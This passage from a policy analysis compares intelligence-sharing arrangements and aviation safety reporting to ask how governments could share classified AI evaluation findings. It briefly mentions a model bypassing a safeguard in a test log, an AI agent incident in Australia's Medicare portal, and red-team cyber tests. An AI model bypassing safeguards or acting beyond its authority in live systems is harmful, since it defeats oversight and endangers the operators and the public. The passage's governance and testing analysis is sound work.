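An authorised official then decides whether the report may go abroad. The main American rules are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, which became public in October 2015 (Aftergood, 2015, *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence*). Under these rules, disclosure means showing a foreign official the report without leaving a copy, and release means handing over a copy. In either case, the authorising official must normally conclude that the recipient will protect the report and won't use it against American interests. If the recipient's security is poor, the authorising official can still approve in exceptional cases where the expected benefit outweighs the likely damage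 from a leak.

The benefit here is to the United States, and the companion *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* gives examples, such as supporting an alliance or getting comparable information in return. The examples do not include protecting foreign ports for their own sake. Sharing intelligence about the recipient country itself generally requires approval from the Director of National Intelligence, partly because it can reveal what the United States collects there. The United States might therefore find it harder to warn Britain about hackers in Britain than about hackers in Belarus.

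In the example, the official approves and Britain gets its copy. Britain can't simply forward it to Brussels. Under originator control, a recipient needs the supplier's consent to pass information on or use it for another purpose. The British analysts therefore have to ask their American counterparts, who pass the request to the agency that wrote the report. That agency should normally answer within seven working days. If the request reaches it on Monday 1 March, the answer is due on Wednesday 10 March, two days after the attack may have begun.

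The agency can answer faster in exceptional cases, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* provides a separate procedure for emergencies. If the agency refuses, it must give its reasons in writing to the American official who made the request, who can then propose different wording. These are obligations between American agencies, so Britain has no right to an answer by any particular date.

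If the Americans agree, Britain can send the report under the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2021). Security officials on both sides must first have agreed that the recipient can protect the information it receives. In the agreement's table of equivalent markings, UK SECRET corresponds to SECRET UE/EU SECRET. Britain abolished its Confidential grade in 2014, so it protects the EU's Confidential documents as though they were Secret.

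Britain encrypts the report and sends it to a registry in the Commission's Secretariat-General. The registry logs classified documents and tracks who holds them. To read the report, a Commission official must have a security clearance and a need to know its contents, so a cleared official who works on fisheries couldn't read it. Clearance follows checks on loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. The Commission must keep the report on secure premises. According to an older NATO directive, such premises should keep out intruders, help to catch disloyal staff, and separate people who need different information.

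If the Commission loses the report or suspects a leak, it must tell Britain immediately, investigate and report what it finds. It also needs Britain's written consent to pass the report to another government, and Britain would have to ask the Americans first, so each additional party adds a request and more delay.

### The tearline

The engineers at the ports are best placed to stop the attack, but most work for private companies, and few crane technicians have a security clearance. Under the EU-UK agreement, a contractor can receive classified information only with the sender's written consent, and needs secure premises and cleared staff where the rules require them.

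A tearline avoids this problem. It is the part of a classified report written for a wider audience, without exposing sources or methods. In the example, the full report contains the intercepted message and the name of the hacker who sent it. The tearline could warn that hackers may try to enter crane-control systems through remote maintenance accounts from 8 March, and advise ports to disable any accounts they don't need. An engineer can act on that warning without knowing whose messages the Americans are reading.

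*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2012, normally requires American agencies to write a tearline for any report that contains threat information and carries the restrictive ORCON marking. Exemptions include the president's daily brief and finished analyses that draw on many kinds of source. The tearline must be consistent with the full report, so an agency can't turn a tentative judgement into a firm one for the wider audience.

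Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline and 24 hours to answer an urgent one. A request is urgent if it concerns an imminent threat to Americans or to the United States, including its infrastructure. A threat to Rotterdam would qualify only if it also threatened the United States, for example because American ports used the same software. The Dutch might then benefit from the faster deadline.

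The reader of a tearline cannot judge the underlying evidence. The American rules partly make up for this in unevaluated reports of threats inside the United States, where the tearline must label the source "potentially credible" or its credibility "undetermined". An earlier version of NATO's information-security directive recommends another way to widen distribution, which is to put the most sensitive material in appendices so that the main text needs less protection.

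US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn foreigners of some threats even without a security agreement. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a current directive called "Duty to Warn", which applies when an agency learns of a specific, impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap somebody, whatever the victim's nationality. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia about a possible attack on large gatherings in Moscow, and later said it had acted under this policy. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as provocation, and on 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city.

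The directive shows that a government can oblige its own agencies to warn even a hostile state. But it is an internal American rule with exceptions to protect sources, and Russia could not have enforced it. It also does not cover threats to data or machinery that put nobody in danger of violence.

### What must each party hand over?

The strongest duty to share is in the agreement between Britain and the United States on signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications), now known as UKUSA. The two countries' intelligence boards signed it in March 1946, and the other Five Eyes countries joined later, Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). Each side promised to supply, "without request and as a matter of routine", the communications intelligence its agencies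 produced, as Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* reported when the text was released.

The UKUSA agreement had different rules for withholding products, such as decoded messages, and methods, such as the techniques used to decode them. A party could withhold a category of product only if the other agreed. It could withhold a method without agreement, but had to notify the other party and describe the method well enough to convey its importance. Minutes from November 1945 in the NSA's archive show that the American side deliberately drafted the two provisions separately. The notice requirement is unusual, because in most arrangements the recipient never learns that something was withheld.

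The agencies shared generously with each other but tightly limited who could read the material inside each government. The *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), which the NSA has declassified, restricted it to people with a need to know and kept the number of "indoctrinated" recipients, those formally briefed on the secret, to a minimum. The partners also kept the agreement secret. Privacy International, a British campaign group that sued to obtain the current terms, notes that the latest public version dates from 1955. Outsiders therefore can't be sure what the agreement requires of the Five Eyes today.

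NATO's rules are broader and oblige members to share less. All 32 members use a common set of markings and minimum standards. Without these, each pair would have to negotiate its own table of equivalents, making 496 tables in all (32 × 31 ÷ 2). In a 1997 agreement, the members promised to protect classified information supplied by NATO or another member, and not to give it to non-members without the originator's consent, but the agreement doesn't require any member to supply intelligence. Common rules also make it easier for a document to reach many governments, which is a reason to keep the most sensitive intelligence in smaller groups.

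The EU-UK agreement protects the classified information that the two sides exchange, but does not oblige them to exchange any. Article 1 states that the agreement is not "a basis to compel the provision or exchange of classified information". While Britain was negotiating its exit from the EU, the UK Government's *Technical Note* (2018) cited the EU's existing agreements with Canada and the United States as precedents. Agreements between individual countries usually have the same limited aim. The UK's 2016 agreement with Luxembourg, for example, protects any classified information that the two countries or their companies exchange. The EU-UK agreement will lapse if the wider trade agreement between the two sides ends, but each side must go on protecting what it has already received.

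The 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement covers nuclear weapons. The ordinary American rules on releasing intelligence exclude "Restricted Data", the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the material that goes into them. A foreign government can receive Restricted Data only under an agreement that meets the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, so Congress had to change the law before the president could conclude this one. The agreement took effect on 4 August 1958, a month after signature, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record.

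Under their Mutual Defense Agreement, the United States and the United Kingdom exchange classified information to improve each other's "atomic weapon design, development, and fabrication capability", as quoted in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy. Each party "will" communicate information, but only if the supplier judges that doing so would promote its own defence without creating an unreasonable risk. The UK Government's *UK USA Amendment Agreement Atomic Energy Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024) now calls that supplier the "originating Party". The wording on materials is firmer. The 2014 version provided that the United States "shall transfer enriched uranium", and the 2024 amendment removed the end date for transfers of materials and equipment, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

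| Arrangement | Duty to send information | What a party may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| UKUSA, 1946 text | Yes, signals intelligence as a matter of routine | Products if the partner agrees; methods after notifying the partner |
| NATO's security rules | None | Anything |
| EU-UK agreement | None, and the text rules out compulsion | Anything |
| 1958 US-UK agreement | Yes, but subject to the supplier's judgement | Anything whose transfer the supplier thinks would not help its defence or would be too risky |

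Only two of the agreements contain a duty to send information, and no court can enforce it. The 1946 text of UKUSA also allowed either side to leave by giving notice.

### When governments stop sharing

Britain and the United States worked closely on both signals intelligence and nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but only the intelligence partnership survived 1946 intact. British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb, and Churchill and Roosevelt had privately agreed in 1944 to continue the collaboration after the war. In August 1946, five months after the signing of UKUSA, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons information with all foreign governments, including Britain's (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Congress had passed it without knowing the terms of the wartime agreements.

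Talks between Britain and the United States about fuller nuclear exchange broke down in 1950, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb and then the British one, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. In October 1957, three weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed that the president would ask Congress to change the law. Britain tested a successful hydrogen bomb two weeks later. The 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Britain regained access after 12 years, partly because it now had something to offer.

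A trade dispute nearly ended the 2016 intelligence agreement between Japan and South Korea. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, after South Korean courts ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. In August South Korea gave notice that it would let the agreement lapse. Under heavy American pressure, it suspended that decision on 22 November, hours before the agreement was due to expire, and fully restored the agreement in 2023.

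Even without the agreement, the two countries could have exchanged intelligence about North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes through the United States under a 2014 arrangement, though more slowly. The agreement also remained in force during the notice period, and South Korea's defence minister said that Japan had used it to ask for information after a North Korean missile test in October. The dispute was therefore more a threat to stop sharing than an actual stop, and it mattered mainly as a political signal.

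The United States gave Ukraine no such period of notice before pausing intelligence sharing in 2025. The director of the CIA confirmed the pause on 5 March, days after a public row between President Trump and President Zelensky. Sharing resumed on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Ukraine lost ground in Russia's Kursk region that week, but its position there was already poor, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed.

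British newspapers reported that Washington had also told Britain not to pass American intelligence to Ukraine. If so, this was an ordinary use of originator control. A country with several suppliers can therefore lose more than it expects when one stops sharing, because some of what the others provide may have come from that supplier.

Leaks test a partnership differently because the recipient or its staff may have caused the damage. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. The British government later said that they included about 58,000 highly classified British documents. Although the leak came from an American agency, Britain did not leave UKUSA or publicly suspend any part of it.

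Germany, which is outside the Five Eyes, reacted more strongly, though not at once. In May 2015, after further revelations that the NSA had used a joint listening station in Bavaria to look for European targets, German media reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had stopped giving the NSA internet data from the station. The service continued to pass on intercepted phone calls and faxes. It reportedly resumed sharing internet data in early 2016, once the Americans agreed to justify each search term.

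### Why does exchange survive some shocks?

The partners in the most durable arrangements depend on each other. Britain and the United States divide up targets and listening posts, so either would lose coverage if it cut the other off. Ukraine gave the United States useful information, especially about Russian weapons. But in March 2025 it needed American intelligence far more urgently than the United States needed Ukraine's, so the United States could stop sharing for a week with little immediate harm to itself.

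Germany's response shows that a partner with valuable data can retaliate by withholding it. Germany stopped sharing one kind of data but continued sharing the rest, which put pressure on the NSA without ending the relationship. South Korea threatened something similar in 2019, but the threat also angered the United States, its most important ally, which limited how far South Korea could go.

Liaison staff help settle smaller disputes. The early UKUSA rules, compared in the NSA's *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices*, provided for each side to keep representatives at the other's agencies. A liaison officer can ask why a report hasn't arrived, explain an awkward refusal to their own agency, and suggest wording that both sides can accept. Liaison officers also have a professional interest in keeping the exchange going.

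Sharing is also harder to stop when agencies send material automatically, because somebody has to decide to stop it and may have to justify that decision to colleagues who rely on what comes back. If an official has to approve each report, sharing can dwindle without anybody deciding that it should. UKUSA's "matter of routine" wording therefore has some practical force, even though no court can enforce it.

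New Zealand's experience is consistent with this. In 1985 the United States cut back military and intelligence ties after New Zealand refused entry to ships that might carry nuclear weapons. New Zealand still stayed in the signals intelligence partnership, where its agencies already shared methods, equipment and staff with the other members.

Historians know most about partnerships that lasted and whose members later opened their files, so the evidence is biased toward those cases. A government can also keep an agreement in force while sending less information, and outsiders would probably not notice. The Five Eyes countries share a language, close military ties and, for much of their history, a common enemy. Any of these might explain the partnership's durability better than its use of liaison officers does.

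The McMahon Act also shows that a change in the law can override these habits of cooperation. American and British scientists had worked together for years, and Britain had contributed to the atomic bomb, but after 1946 American officials who wanted to keep helping British colleagues risked prosecution if they revealed restricted information.

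## Could classified channels carry AI evaluation findings?

States exchange classified information most easily when a government owns the secret and cleared officials handle it at both ends. Findings about frontier models often meet neither condition, because a company owns the model and the people who test it or must act on the result may have no clearance. Classified channels could still carry a small but important part of what the institutes learn, and the United States has begun to provide for classified model tests.

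### Where the fit is poor

A security agreement protects information that belongs to a government. When CAISI tests an unreleased model, the government may own the results, but the developer's terms still limit what CAISI can do with them. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), offers developers protections on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure in return for early access. Classifying the results as Secret would add government rules on top of the developer's terms. A British recipient might then need consent from both an American agency and an American company to pass anything on.

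Classification can also keep a developer from seeing findings about its own product. The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but an engineer without a clearance can't read a classified log that shows how a model bypassed a safeguard.

Safety institutes hire from universities and AI companies, and some of their researchers are foreign, such as the American who leads UK AISI's red team. With rare exceptions, US agencies grant security clearances only to US citizens, and a new top-level clearance often takes more than six months. An institute could split its staff into cleared and uncleared teams, but the person who best understands an odd result might not be cleared to see it.

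The Network's membership doesn't match any alliance either. Its ten members form 45 pairs, of which the four Five Eyes countries account for six. NATO also accounts for six, but three are the same, so the two alliances together connect nine of the 45. Separate agreements, such as the EU's with Britain and Japan's with South Korea, connect some of the others. An institute trying to send one classified message to the whole Network would have to use several agreements with different markings, and leave out any member with which it had no agreement.

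Findings also go out of date faster than their classification would normally expire. A US document normally stays classified for ten years unless an official sets an earlier date. Open-weight models follow closed ones so closely on cyber tasks that anyone may be able to download a model with the skill described in a document less than a year after it is written.

Finally, most of the people who must act on a cyber finding work outside government. The June order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need help. Few of them employ anyone with a clearance, so someone would have to rewrite a classified report before they could act on it. Volunteers, who may live in any country, maintain much of the software these organisations share. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws together and distribute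 patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the clearinghouse could strengthen defences if operators get timely information they can act on.

### Classified testing in the United States

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place in a classified setting. Within a week the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted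 from US government website* (2026) reported.

Experts from other agencies can join these evaluations and give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce the institute has chaired since November 2024. Its first members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. TRAINS covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It solves part of the staffing problem within one country, because a civilian institute with no weapons designers can borrow them from a national laboratory.

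Some tests need secret data. To check a chatbot's answer about nuclear bomb design, a tester has to know the correct answer, which in the United States is usually classified as Restricted Data. In October 2024 President Biden directed the Energy Department to develop tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including some that use Restricted Data. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, had already begun testing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting.

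The agency later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs of dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, in a form the company's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for Claude. People in other countries could therefore benefit from the filter without their governments seeing any weapons data. Much less is public about chemical and biological tests. TRAINS covers both subjects, but it is unclear from NIST's description whether the testers use classified data.

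The June order requires a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers can then choose to submit for review. The order doesn't mention allied governments or foreign safety institutes. Britain learned of December's encryption discovery through intelligence agencies' own channels, but there is no announced route for sharing a CAISSI finding from a classified test with a foreign institute.

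### Adapting the channel

An institute could publish most of its findings and put the secret parts in a classified annex. American intelligence agencies already do this with their annual threat assessment, but no safety institute has announced such an annex for a model test. The public part could follow ISED's advice on reporting evaluations, but the institute should also disclose that an annex exists and whether it changes the conclusion, because readers may otherwise mistake a partial result for the whole.

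Export controls offer a precedent for this division. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American officials have for decades published thresholds, such as the key length of an encryption product, while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could likewise publish the level of hacking skill that triggers a review and keep the test itself secret. So far, the White House has kept both the level and the test secret.

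Tearlines could also be ready sooner if testers drafted them before the first run. Testers know roughly what results are possible, so they could write one for each. A cyber test might need three versions: the model failed, it broke in with human help, or it broke in alone. Security officials would approve the wording in advance, and after the test the testers would pick the right version and add a few facts. Intelligence agencies routinely write tearlines, but drafting them before an AI test remains a proposal.

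Under ordinary originator control, the recipient must wait for permission to pass information on. An agreement could instead list events that release the information automatically, such as the launch of the model, a patch for the flaw, or an attack that uses it. If none of these happened within 30 days, the recipient could pass the information on unless the originator objected in writing. Similarly, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details even without a patch. Intelligence agencies would resist giving up their veto, so the institutes would probably have to start with findings that reveal no intelligence source. Slides from NIST (2026) list a memorandum of understanding with UK AISI, which would be a natural place for such terms.

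Developers could consent to the same terms when they grant access, so the institute wouldn't have to negotiate over every finding. Anthropic and OpenAI let the British and American institutes share results from their joint tests in 2024, but standing consent with automatic triggers would be new. CAISI renegotiated its older agreements with developers in 2026 and could do so again to add a clause on sharing findings with foreign partners.

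Staff seconded from one institute to another could read a classified finding in the host's building and advise on what their own government needs to know. The host would have to recognise the visitor's clearance, and the visitor could take home only what the host released. The institutes' bilateral agreements include staff exchanges, but no public example exists of a visitor working on a classified model test.

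Two institutes could also bring the model, the tasks and their cleared testers to one secure facility. Both would watch the same runs, so neither would have to rely on the other's summary. CAISI's agreements allow a domestic version of this, with testers from several agencies. The Network's largest joint exercise was a much easier case because AISI and its partners drew the tasks from public benchmarks. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) warns that access through secure facilities is difficult to scale and typically requires lengthy legal agreements. A joint facility would therefore suit a few tests of the most dangerous capabilities.

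### Testing a model without seeing it

A partner might not need to receive a finding if it could run its own test. But one side usually has to reveal a secret first, because either the developer hands over the model's weights or the tester sends the developer its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that current methods are particularly weak at protecting the tester.

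A secure enclave can protect both. It is a sealed computing environment whose memory even the owner of the machine can't read. A test in one works as follows:

1. The tester writes the test program using made-up data, and both sides review and approve it.
2. The chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the program they approved.
3. The developer sends its model and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted.
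4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results only to the people named in the agreement.
5. The enclave shuts down and deletes what is left.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the other 96% of the time agreeing what to run.

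In August 2026 Google announced a test in which the company and its testers, one of them a foreign government's institute, kept real secrets from each other. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the Singapore institute and AVERI, a research institute that specialises in AI evaluation, tested one of Google's Gemini models with confidential questions. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's questions were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

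But the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was small and had been on sale for a year, and the test consisted of questions and answers. A test like Zero Energy is a much bigger job, because an enclave would have to contain the whole simulated network or connect to it safely. Large models also run across many chips, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal details of the model.

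CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason why models, data or benchmarks might have to stay confidential, but none of the published trials used classified material. Evaluation in an enclave also requires the home state's permission, so it would not have avoided the June directive against Anthropic, for example.

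### One finding, four audiences

Suppose CAISSI finishes testing an unreleased American model on 3 May 2027. In nine runs out of ten, the model uses a previously unknown flaw to break into a file-transfer program that banks and hospitals use in dozens of countries. CAISSI reports the flaw to the program's maker the same day, through the ordinary unclassified route, and the maker promises a patch by 24 May. The model's developer plans to release it on 1 June.

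The schedule below is invented, and assumes that the developer agreed to it before the test.

| Audience | What it receives | By when | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest ally, here Britain | The full classified report, with scores, settings, prompts and logs of the attack | 5 May | Check the result, search its own systems for signs of the same attack, and ask the developer for access to repeat the test |
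| Cleared partner, here France | A Secret summary with the finding, the test conditions, the name of the program and temporary defences, but no attack details | 10 May | Protect government systems and privately warn the most exposed operators |
| Network member with no suitable security agreement | An unclassified, confidential tearline: restrict outside access to the program and prepare to install an urgent patch on 24 May | 17 May | Alert its cyber agency and line up staff, but not check the evidence |
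| Public | The patch and advice on installing it, then a report on the model's capability that mentions the classified annex | 24 May for the patch, 1 June for the report | Install the patch, and question the test's methods |

If somebody attacks the program before the patch is ready, every Network member gets the warning within 24 hours and the public gets advice on temporary defences. If the patch is late, CAISSI can delay the public report once, by 14 days, and must explain why in writing.

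The Network member hears 12 days after Britain. If open-weight models take four to seven months from this model's release to match it, they might do so between 1 October 2027 and 1 January 2028. Britain would then have 149 to 241 days to prepare, and the Network member 5 to 8 per cent less. That is a small loss of time in return for limiting the spread of a working attack, as long as everyone meets the deadlines. A member that heard nothing until 1 June could still have installed the patch on 24 May, but wouldn't have known how urgent it was.

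The larger difference is in what each recipient can learn. The patch fixes one flaw, but the model can look for others. Britain has the logs, so it can study how the model found the flaw, which may help it defend other programs. The Network member has one useful instruction and has to trust CAISSI that it is the right one.

### The case against

Once officials have a classified channel, they may put too much into it. They can go to prison for leaking a secret but are rarely punished for marking a harmless document Secret. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. A new document that draws on a secret must also normally carry that secret's classification. A score from a classified benchmark could therefore remain secret even after customers were able to measure much the same thing themselves.

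Events in Washington in 2026 support this worry. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. However, CAISSI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI still appeared in July. Analysts in the same article thought the institute would probably share less with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control.

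The government and the developers don't have to publish the results of the new reviews, or even disclose which companies took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explained in September. Later in the autumn, the administration refused to give key documents about the testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

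Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders know about the router error in Zero Energy only because UK AISI published the conditions of the test. Under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch errors.

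Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified tests. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on developers for money. But because they depend on the US government, a foreign partner might want its own expert present.

Delay is a more practical objection. If the warning to the Network member needed two consecutive requests for consent, each could take the usual seven working days. If the first request was sent on 5 May, the second answer could arrive as late as 25 May, a day after the patch came out.

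A central collection of classified findings is also an attractive target. The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers may go after federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

Most countries would get very little from any of this. Only 35 of the 193 UN member states belong to the Network or the EU. The other 158, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, would learn of the finding when the public did, even though their hospitals may use the same file-transfer program.

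Supporters of classified exchange can reply that, without it, governments would share some findings with nobody. No government will email nuclear weapons data or a working attack on unpatched software to ten institutes. An American official who knows that British colleagues must follow similar security rules can send them the logs, and the British can help write a safe warning for everyone else. Prepared tearlines and automatic triggers would also prevent much of the delay.

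This argument for classified channels is convincing for weapons data and unfixed flaws, but much weaker for scores, test settings and general warnings, which an institute can share under an ordinary promise of confidentiality. Over-classification is harder to fix because it comes from officials' incentives, but setting an early expiry date for the classification would limit the damage. American officials can already do this, and six months would often be long enough for a cyber finding. Countries excluded from the classified channel need a warning that is unclassified from the start, which any institute can send without a security agreement.

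## What does aviation teach about sharing safety information?

The countries that would be left out of a classified AI channel already receive safety warnings about foreign aircraft under the 1944 Chicago Convention, which has 193 member states. The treaty created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets common rules in the treaty's annexes. ICAO audits regulators but can't fine a state that breaks a rule.

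### Warnings from the state of design

ICAO's *Annex 8* (2010) sets out how safety warnings about aircraft are shared. It places the main duty to warn on the "state of design", the country with jurisdiction over whoever is responsible for an aircraft's design. The state of design corresponds roughly to an AI developer's home state. ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022) has replaced the 2010 text but still has a section on these responsibilities.

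Suppose a Kenyan airline buys the country's first jet of a new Brazilian type.

1. Kenya registers the jet and tells Brazil.
2. A mechanic in Nairobi finds a crack in a wing part. Kenya must have a system that gets such reports to the Brazilian manufacturer.
3. Brazil must have a system for receiving the reports, deciding whether to act and working out what to do.
4. Brazil sends the resulting instructions to every state that has told it such a jet is on its register, and to any other state that asks.
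5. Kenya adopts the instructions as they stand, or assesses them and decides for itself.

Registering the jet entitles Kenya to the warning, so nobody has to decide whether Kenya is a close enough ally. The annex also covers modifications. If a company in a third country designs a change to the jet, that country must warn every state that has a jet with that change on its register. AI would need a similar rule because companies often adapt models that others built.

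However, the duty covers only information that the state of design "has found necessary" for safety, so a state that is worried but undecided doesn't have to send anything.

Politics can also interfere with sharing safety information. A working paper for the ICAO Assembly warns that political and economic measures may affect aviation safety, and asks every state to acknowledge the safety information issued by the state of design.

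### Who can join an investigation?

When an aircraft crashes abroad, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2020) requires the country where it crashed to notify the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. That country must use the quickest means available and must not wait for complete information.

If a country doesn't know that a serious aviation incident happened there, the state where the aircraft is registered or the operator's state must notify it. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have had to tell Australia about the agent in Australia's Medicare portal. But the US government might not have known either, so the rule would also need to require the developer to tell its own government.

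States have different rights in the investigation:

| State | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed or built | Send a representative who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and join discussions of the cause |
| One that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | Send a representative, perhaps only for the matters it helped with |
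| One whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | Send an expert who can visit the scene, hear about progress, and receive publicly releasable facts and the final report |

A summary by the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation branch, also lists the states that designed or built the engines. Britain may therefore take part in the investigation when an aircraft with British engines crashes abroad.

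Representatives can't reveal the investigation's findings without the investigating state's consent, but they can report to their own governments so that those governments can take safety action. This arrangement is more practical than strict originator control.

The participating states have 60 days to comment on a draft report. The investigating state must either amend the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments. It should publish within a year if possible. If it publishes nothing for too long, other participants can ask to release the safety issues themselves, and ICAO recommends treating a lack of reply within 30 days as permission. An AI agreement that released findings automatically after 30 days would therefore have a precedent.

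States don't always follow these rules. In December 2022, 45 months after a 2019 crash, Ethiopia published its final report. US investigators complained that Ethiopia had not properly attached their comments, and they published the comments on their own. According to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*, new standards will require immediate access to all evidence from November 2028.

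### Reporting without punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported this to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to a regulator that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received about two million reports since it began, recently at a rate of roughly 100,000 a year.

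A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation on record in the previous five years.

EU Regulation 376/2014 covers both compulsory and voluntary reporting, and ICAO lists it as an example of a law that protects safety information. Staff must report specified events within 72 hours, and their employers can't punish them for what they report unless they acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard for an obvious risk. Rules from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, require design companies to collect reports of errors and near misses as well as actual failures.

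ICAO's *Annex 19* extends the principle to all member states. Its second edition requires them to protect voluntary reports and recommends that they protect compulsory ones too. States may use the protected information only for safety unless an exception applies. According to ICAO's safety manual, this protects organisations as well as individuals. A regulator that learns of a faulty part can still order airlines to replace it, because the protection doesn't prevent corrective action.

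A state that finds safety information of interest to other states must forward it "as soon as possible", but the states must first agree how to protect it. Agreeing on the terms in advance would remove the delay caused by negotiating them. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), which has applied since 26 November, keeps an appendix on protecting safety data and the people who supply it.

Denmark's experience suggests that people report more when they are protected from punishment. After a Danish law introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980 in the first year. A rise in incidents is unlikely to explain such a large increase. But the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for failing to report, so protection may not explain all of it either.

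### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual didn't explain it.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down, so foreign regulators received the kind of warning that Annex 8 requires. The directive didn't name MCAS, although Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later.

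In an internal risk assessment dated 3 December, the FAA also estimated that without a fix the worldwide fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the directive to control the risk until Boeing had changed the software. It assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, according to a later investigation by the US House transportation committee.

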